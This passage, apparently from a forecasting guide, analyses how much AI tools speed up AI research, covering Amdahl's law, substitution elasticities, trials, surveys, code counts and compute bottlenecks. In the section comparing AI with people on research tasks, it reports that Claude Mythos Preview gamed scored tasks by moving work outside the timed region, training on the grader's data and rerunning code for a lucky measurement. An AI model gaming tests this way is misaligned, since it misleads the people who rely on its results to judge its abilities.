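Suppose the example laboratory gives its researchers AI tools that make them ten times as productive at tasks that used to fill four fifths of their time. The formula above still applies, with time in place of money. If the laboratory needs all tasks in fixed proportion, a project that took 100 hours used to need 80 hours on the automated tasks and 20 on the rest. It now needs 8 hours on the automated tasks and 20 on the rest, so output per person rises by a factor of 100/28, or about 3.6. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take 20 hours, so output per person would rise only fivefold. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

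If tasks can partly replace one another, researchers can do more of the work that automation has made easy and less of the work that is still hard. For example, a laboratory might run many rough simulations instead of designing one careful experiment. The table shows how much this adds.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | AI ten times as productive | AI infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 3.6 times | 5 times |
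| 0.3 | 4.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4.9 times | 25 times |
| 0.61 | 5.2 times | 62 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | No limit |

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the American economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61 for AI research, which comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. Neither figure comes from observing AI research. This uncertainty changes the answer by less than a factor of two when tools are ten times as productive. It changes the answer far more for infinitely productive AI, so a precise ceiling deserves little weight.

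All these figures assume that people move to the remaining tasks when AI frees up their time. In the fixed-proportions case, they then spend 71% of their hours on work that used to take 20%. If they can't switch, perhaps because programmers don't know how to design experiments, output there does not rise at all. In a simple calculation of the effect of infinitely productive AI, Jones and Tonetti keep the number of workers on the other tasks fixed. Applied to the example with σ at 0.5, their formula gives a limit of 5 instead of 25. A forecaster who borrows a value of σ therefore needs to check which assumption about moving workers goes with it.

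AI may also do a task better instead of faster. Tadepalli treats the two as interchangeable within a task, so excellent work counts the same as adequate work done faster. This understates the gain when good work on one task reduces the need for others. If AI chose experiments so well that the laboratory needed only half as many attempts per discovery, the human work per discovery would also halve. With fixed proportions, the gain would rise from 3.6-fold to 7.1-fold and the limit from 5-fold to 10-fold.

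Mistakes by the AI reduce the gain. If checking its work added 10 hours to each project, the total would be 38 hours instead of 28, and the gain would fall to 2.6-fold. Benjamin Jones expects laboratories to add such checks wherever one failure can ruin a project. He thinks AI systems that can check their own work may be critical to using AI for a larger share of tasks.

The gain also grows as the share of work left to people shrinks.

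| Share of original time left to people | Tenfold AI, σ = 0 | Infinite AI, σ = 0 | Tenfold AI, σ = 0.5 | Infinite AI, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 8.1 | 400 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 | 9.6 | 10,000 |

With fixed proportions, halving the human share doubles the ceiling on the speedup, whether the share falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But tools that make the automated work ten times faster can never speed up the whole by more than ten times. When people do only 1% of the original work, the speed of the AI is almost the only limit.

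### Will people always be a bottleneck?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) applies the economists' case to research. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

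If some essential tasks are never automated, they permanently limit growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The usual reply is that as machines get cheaper and better, the work that still needs people accounts for more of the cost, so there is more to gain from automating it.

Historical evidence gives this reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. Firms automate a task when a machine and a worker cost about the same, so the gain came after the switch, as machines kept improving faster than people.

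These estimates are shaky, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge when machines took them over. If automation was actually half as fast as they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Automation can also be slow. Over the same period, machines took over only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and economic growth did not accelerate.

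AI research may go much faster. Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Across his range for the spread of task lengths, the estimate varies from 30% to 73%. If people still do 20% of the original work, as in the example, two doublings at the central rate would leave them with about 3%.

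That calculation assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. It also relies on 96 tasks with known completion times, most of them in software. Deciding which line of research to pursue has no known completion time, and success at it is much harder to score. If the last tasks left to humans are hard for reasons other than length, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

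New work for people can also appear, for instance when new instruments create new tasks. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the main tasks but people still do a large share of the work. A laboratory may also decide to keep people in charge of approving experiments even if AI could do it.

Still, growth can accelerate indefinitely even if people never lose their last task. Aghion and colleagues get steady growth from continuous automation because they fix its pace in advance. In Tadepalli's model, better AI also automates the remaining tasks sooner, so automation can speed itself up. For growth to keep accelerating, the human share has to shrink fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the supply of AI labour has to grow fast enough too. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how large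 the human share will be at each date.

### Common mistakes

In the example, four fifths of the work becomes ten times as fast and one fifth is unchanged. With fixed proportions, the overall speed-up is 3.6, because the work takes 0.8 / 10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time. Averaging the two speed-ups by their original shares of time gives 8.2, which is too high. An ordinary average is correct only if the weights are shares of time after people start using the AI. Here these are 29% and 71%, and 0.29 × 10 + 0.71 × 1 comes to 3.6. Survey data on how researchers spend their time now therefore needs a different formula from data on how they spent it before they used AI.

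Average benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. Benjamin Jones notes that the percentage of questions answered correctly is a sensible measure for an exam, but the weakest tasks should count for more in designing a rocket, where one error can destroy the result.

Another mistake is to treat the share of tasks automated as the share of progress gained. Automating 80% of tasks adds nothing if the machines are no more productive for their cost than the people they replace. The share also has to be measured against all research work. Suppose coding took a quarter of researchers' time and AI now writes four fifths of the code ten times as fast. If research still needs the same mix of tasks, output per person rises by only 22%.

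A rise in output per person does not speed up progress by the same factor, because people account for only half of the example laboratory's research effort. A 3.6-fold rise in their output raises effort by its square root, about 1.9-fold. If λ is one, discoveries come about 1.9 times as fast at first. Doubling the speed of progress would take a fourfold rise in output per person, and perhaps more if computing power runs short.

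Published estimates vary widely on how much faster staff would have to work for progress to double. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that they would have to work about five times as fast. It interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic as implying about 40 times, which it considers far too high.

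Even a correctly calculated speed-up may not last. If automation went no further and the laboratory's other inputs kept growing as before, its efficiency would end up 1.9 times as high as it would have been without the automation. Efficiency usually triples every year, so this is a lead of about seven months. If the AI did the same four fifths of the work infinitely fast, the lead would be just under nine months.

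## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

The tenfold gain from AI tools in the last example was an assumption. Measurements of real tools range from a slowdown to an eightfold gain. The tools improved quickly between 2025 and 2026, which explains part of this range, but the studies also measured different things.

### What uplift can mean

METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much AI increases the total value of the work they get done.

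Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer, still splitting the day equally, finishes four documents and eight changes. The old workload of four documents and four changes would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new workload would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of changes, it rises 1.41-fold.

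The three numbers move further apart as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, uplift becomes 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for new tasks. Uplift in value lies between the other two as long as people choose their work sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Such work raises uplift on new tasks far more than it raises value.

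Forecasters need the uplift in value because it measures how much AI adds to the human part of research effort. Redwood Research also distinguishes between doubling every employee's speed and doubling the number of employees, which is worth much less.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the tools. Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Those with AI took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide.

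For METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen experienced contributors to well-known open-source projects listed 246 tasks they planned to do, which took two hours on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

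The trial studied people using early-2025 tools on code they already knew well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about researchers today. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect people believed the tools had and the measured effect is more relevant, because most later figures for uplift rely on what people believe.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of 1.22 and 1.04 times. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis (TFD, 2026), found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

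METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held some tasks back for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This problem had already affected the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes how one participant held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

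METR had cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other things while an agent worked, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to set tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part, and a trial of the same size would be less likely to detect an effect.

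### Surveys

Surveys are cheap, and companies can use them to study models that outsiders cannot use. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked three questions about the value of their work with AI, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked how much faster AI made their tasks, the median was 3x.

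On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. But the first METR trial measured a slowdown around March 2025, so their memories of that period may be too favourable.

The sample was not representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and contacts. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could check public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

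Anthropic's staff report a larger uplift. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, gives an average self-reported uplift of about 4x compared with using no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a median of about 4x from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. By autumn 2026, some self-reports had reached about 12x.

The poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys instead think of how long their current work would take without AI, which overstates the gain. Anthropic itself expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four. Redwood Research's best guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also criticised Anthropic for publishing its figure without explaining what it meant.

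METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that part of the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

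Such answer options can be coarse. Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey*, for example, offered "I get 0-20% more done in the same time", which covers both a negligible gain and a useful one.

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers as well as the people who use the tools. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare their predictions with what they later report.

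### Counting code

Companies record every change to their code, so they can count output without asking anyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.

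The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using it with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% at first and reached 1.5 times the old level as developers gained experience. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

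The additional pull requests were larger than before, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the rise. The downside was in code review, where each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

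*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output through later stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who now seem not to use AI use it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

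| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, which is consistent with unautomated tasks limiting the overall gain. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it. They also found that the number of new apps had grown across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

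These results may not carry over to AI research, because the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and AI researchers run a lot of code they never release. But the table shows how much a forecast depends on which stage the forecaster counts.

### Does eight times the code mean twice the research?

*When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

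Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in a 2026 note that the figure still implies an uplift above two. His simplest model multiplies coding and other research work together, each with an exponent equal to its share of researchers' time before AI. If AI does nothing for the other work, then

uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β here is the share of time that went on coding, not the difficulty of finding ideas. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, uplift is √8, or 2.83.

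This model has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one. Kwa then tried other values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
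| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If σ is low, people spend less time on coding as it gets faster and put the time they save into research. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed is enough. By coincidence, the two effects nearly cancel when output rises about 7.4-fold, so the estimate hardly depends on σ. It will depend more on σ if output keeps growing. A twentyfold rise would give an estimate of 4.5 with σ at 1 but only 3.4 with σ at 0.5.

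The estimate depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa set it at 0.5 because most people he asked found that reasonable. If the share was only a quarter, the simplest model gives an uplift of 1.7. The uplift exceeds two only if the share was above a third.

Kwa also considered that AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which lowers the range to 2.3–2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5. He thinks AI probably helps with other work too, and a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the simplest estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

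The main objections concern the eightfold count. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes a rough middle value of 1.83, which cuts the growth in real output to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. He doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the old level.

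Researchers may also write code of little use, or write it for fun. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The simplest model then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's guess.

The GitHub data add to these doubts. With a σ of 0.25, Kwa's equations would imply that coding has become about 270 times as fast and that researchers spend 1.5% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. Either coding and other work substitute for each other more easily in AI research than the stages of production do in public software, or much of Anthropic's new code adds little. Kwa assumes the former, but the code count alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

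### Comparing AI with people on research tasks

Tests can show whether AI has the skills that research needs. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

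The task also has a clear score, which makes it easier for AI and leaves room for cheating. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts from its results.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had made a poor decision, and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model that could see how the session ended judged whether the researcher's choice or the AI's was better. It picked the AI's choice 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments when the researcher's choice was strong, it picked the AI's choice only about 20% of the time. The models are improving, since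 the share rose from 51% to 64%, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

Longer projects come closer to real research. Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models.

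Everyday use exposes weaknesses that these tests miss. After one optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, still places that model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

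### Choosing and converting a measure

Each kind of claim calls for a different measure.

| Claim | Suitable measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up a particular task | Randomised trial | Gains from doing different work |
| Staff get more useful work done | Survey about value, including managers | Whether the answers are accurate |
| Staff produce more code | Accepted changes before and after adoption | How much the extra code is worth |
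| AI can do a kind of research task | Timed test against people | How much of the job such tasks make up |
| AI is producing discoveries | Share of technical advances that came from AI | Whether people would have found them anyway |

AI companies rarely publish the last of these, and Cunningham and colleagues include it among the data they would most like to see.

To convert a coding figure into research uplift, a forecaster first needs to know whether it measures code per hour of coding or total code. When σ is below one, people spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster, so an eightfold rise in code per hour implies a smaller uplift than an eightfold rise in total code. If coding originally took half of researchers' time and σ is 0.5, the uplifts are 2.2 and 2.75 respectively.

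The next steps are to correct for wordiness and low-value code, then raise the result to the power of coding's original share of time. Suppose researchers at the example laboratory merge eight times as much code, and coding used to take half their time. As before, total research effort rises by the square root of the increase in output per person.

| Assumption | Useful code | Output per person | Research effort |
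|---|---|---|---|
| All lines count equally | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Half of the remainder is also worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |

If λ is one, the laboratory at first makes discoveries 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast. This calculation excludes any help AI gives with work other than coding, which the forecaster should estimate separately.

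An uplift figure is probably too high if it comes from asking how long current work would take without AI. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. This produces a speedup of 3.9, even if the website is barely useful. A large rise in lines of code with little change in finished projects also suggests that the figure is too high, as does a figure that implies something clearly false about how researchers work, such as that they spend almost no time coding.

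Claims about individual breakthroughs also tend to look weaker when checked. In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, some reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up on each report and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

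## Checking whether compute or training time holds research back

When AI tools raise each researcher's output 3.6-fold, the example laboratory's research effort rises about 1.9-fold, assuming extra thinking can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. AI helps researchers come up with ideas and write code faster, but they still have to find out which ideas work, usually by training test models. If the chips are already in full use and every idea needs a test, thinking faster only adds to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

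### Combining labour with experimental compute

Economists usually combine the two inputs with the same kind of formula that they use for tasks:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is experimental compute, meaning the computing power used to test ideas, and L is the labour of people and AI systems. Both start at 1, and γ (gamma) is compute's initial share of research spending. Here σ measures how easily labour can replace compute, so it may differ from the σ between tasks. If σ is below one and compute stays at its starting level, research effort cannot exceed γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its own starting level, however much labour the laboratory adds. If σ is one or more, adding labour can raise research effort without limit.

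The table shows how far research effort rises in the example laboratory, which spends half its budget on compute, if its compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour 3.6 times as productive | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rise | No rise | No rise |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 1.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 1.9 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.1 times | 35 times | No limit |

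As with tasks, the value of σ matters most for very large gains, although a value near zero blocks even a 3.6-fold one.

A shortage of compute can build up gradually. If σ is 0.5, a 1% increase in labour at first raises research effort by 0.5%. After labour becomes 3.6 times as productive, another 1% increase in labour adds only 0.22%, while a 1% increase in compute adds 0.78%. A laboratory in this position would benefit from shifting its budget towards chips.

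In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sets out the objection that scarce compute would limit progress. With a σ of 0.83, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up AI software progress only about thirtyfold. A commenter on the post objects that the formula treats today's mix of staff and chips as balanced. Suppose the world had today's chips but only one, slow, AI researcher. The same formula would imply that extra labour could speed up research at most thirtyfold, but today's companies probably already do research more than thirty times as fast as that one person would. Companies can move money between hiring and chips, which pushes them towards a balance, but they may not reach it if good researchers are scarce.

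### Two estimates from the same data

Economists can estimate σ from what companies buy. When staff become more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs down uses more computing power per employee. The size of that shift gives σ:

log(K/H) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is their pay and p is the price of computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this to OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. That gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. They took staff numbers from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates.

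They first used raw computing power as K and estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour replaces compute easily. They then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests about as large as the company's main training runs, which they calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour hardly replaces experiments.

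The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to pay. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can easily replace another. But training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with staff.

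Each version has a serious weakness. If raw computing power were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not change σ, but σ changes completely. The near-frontier version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not affect σ, but keeping it constant matters because this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption.

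Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and price calculations, and report that the results were qualitatively similar. The near-frontier estimate never rose above 0.13, but one way of calculating compute prices lowered the other estimate to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of one.

A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the companies' behaviour. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and nothing could replace them, hiring more researchers would not have helped. Yet companies doubled or tripled their staff every year, and efficiency kept improving. Perhaps researchers learned more from small tests, or much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

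### An experiment to settle the question

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers can learn little more from existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Random budgets would avoid a problem with company records, where growth in staff and computing power may both result from the same rush of investment.

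Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, perhaps using AI workers to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour may be too small a change for estimating σ. In the example laboratory, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell these increases apart. A tenfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 for the same values of σ, and these differences would be much easier to detect in a trial.

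Ho and Whitfill admit that such experiments may be impractical. Testing whether a discovery works at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a leading company's training run, and few organisations have that much.

### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest goes to experiments, but also to machine-written training data and models that the companies never release. If a company like OpenAI gave up final training runs, it would have only about 11% more compute for everything else.

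These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs and waiting. The results are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research uses a third as much compute as training, although the press report may have counted some experiments as training.

Ho and Whitfill guess that leading companies spend 59–75% of their research budgets on compute and the rest on people, with a central value of two thirds for compute. At that central value, if σ is one, a 3.6-fold rise in labour productivity raises research effort 1.5-fold, compared with 1.9-fold under an even split. The return to extra labour alone is then a third of r, which is below one for all their estimates of r for AI software.

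OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for AI coding, which implies that this share was below 1% at the start of the year. According to OpenAI, by mid-August AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI work a day at customer prices, with the top tenth using more than $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that this spending has recently doubled about once a month.

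Running AI workers also uses chips. Suppose the example laboratory has a fixed number of chips and diverts a fifth of its experimental compute to running the AI that makes its staff 3.6 times as productive. Research effort then rises to 1.7 times its previous level if σ is 1, rises to 1.3 times that level if σ is 0.5, and falls by a fifth if σ is zero.

### Gains that need larger training runs

A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of training runs, which may slow algorithmic progress even if experiments are plentiful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by removing or replacing parts of a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computing power it needed. Most modern improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying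 the separate gains.

The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy standard of text prediction to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the advantage of early transformers was 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added 3.7-fold, and all other improvements added only 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. For runs about a millionth the size of those in 2023, total progress may have been only twentyfold.

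Efficiency can therefore appear to rise without any new ideas. If a company keeps the same modern design and uses 4.1 times as much training compute each year, its efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

This matters for any forecast that holds compute fixed. Suppose larger training runs account for a 1.63-fold gain within the example laboratory's yearly threefold gain. If the runs stopped growing, efficiency would rise only 1.84-fold a year. With research effort still tripling, r would be 0.56 instead of one. A forecaster who credits the whole threefold gain to research would expect too much from automated researchers. Davidson concedes a related point, that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and that with fixed hardware there would be no new scales.

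But the evidence for this limit is weak. Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude, and its largest models had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The study also did not test improvements in training data or post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which fits its view that much of the progress comes from better data. If that view is right, automated researchers might still make fast progress with a fixed supply of chips by building better training data and practice tasks.

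### The time needed to train a model

A laboratory with plenty of chips still has to wait for training runs to finish, which takes about three months for a leading model. Suppose the example laboratory produces one model a year, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. If λ is one, a 1.9-fold rise in research effort cuts the research to 4.8 months and the whole cycle to 7.8 months, so new models arrive only 1.5 times as fast. Even if research took no time, they would arrive only four times as fast. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, so training time slows progress less than this example suggests.

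A laboratory can also use efficiency gains to train a model faster instead of making it better. If the example laboratory halves a three-month training run, it loses half of its effective compute. Since its effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, this is a one-off loss of about 3.3 months of progress, but the laboratory saves 1.5 months on every model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how retraining affects an acceleration already under way. Its central assumption is that the efficiency of AI software must double five times before the pace of research doubles. To halve the whole cycle, the laboratory must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the pace of research, retraining would make acceleration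 take twice as long.

Forethought also simulated the period after AI takes over all research, with efficiency initially doubling every two to six weeks. The table shows how long efficiency takes to reach infinity in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency before research goes twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
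| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These delays are much longer than 20% because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research. The simpler calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Retraining therefore matters most if full automation arrives suddenly. Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, avoid the delay because they work on an existing model.

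Training time is one example of a wider limit on how much work can happen at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by Philip Trammell that standard models wrongly place no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Ho and Whitfill point out that the models therefore imply that enough AI researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to build on others.

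### Getting more from the same chips

A laboratory that is short of compute can run smaller tests. If researchers can predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Researchers already do this, so research would speed up only if they got better at it. Small tests can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

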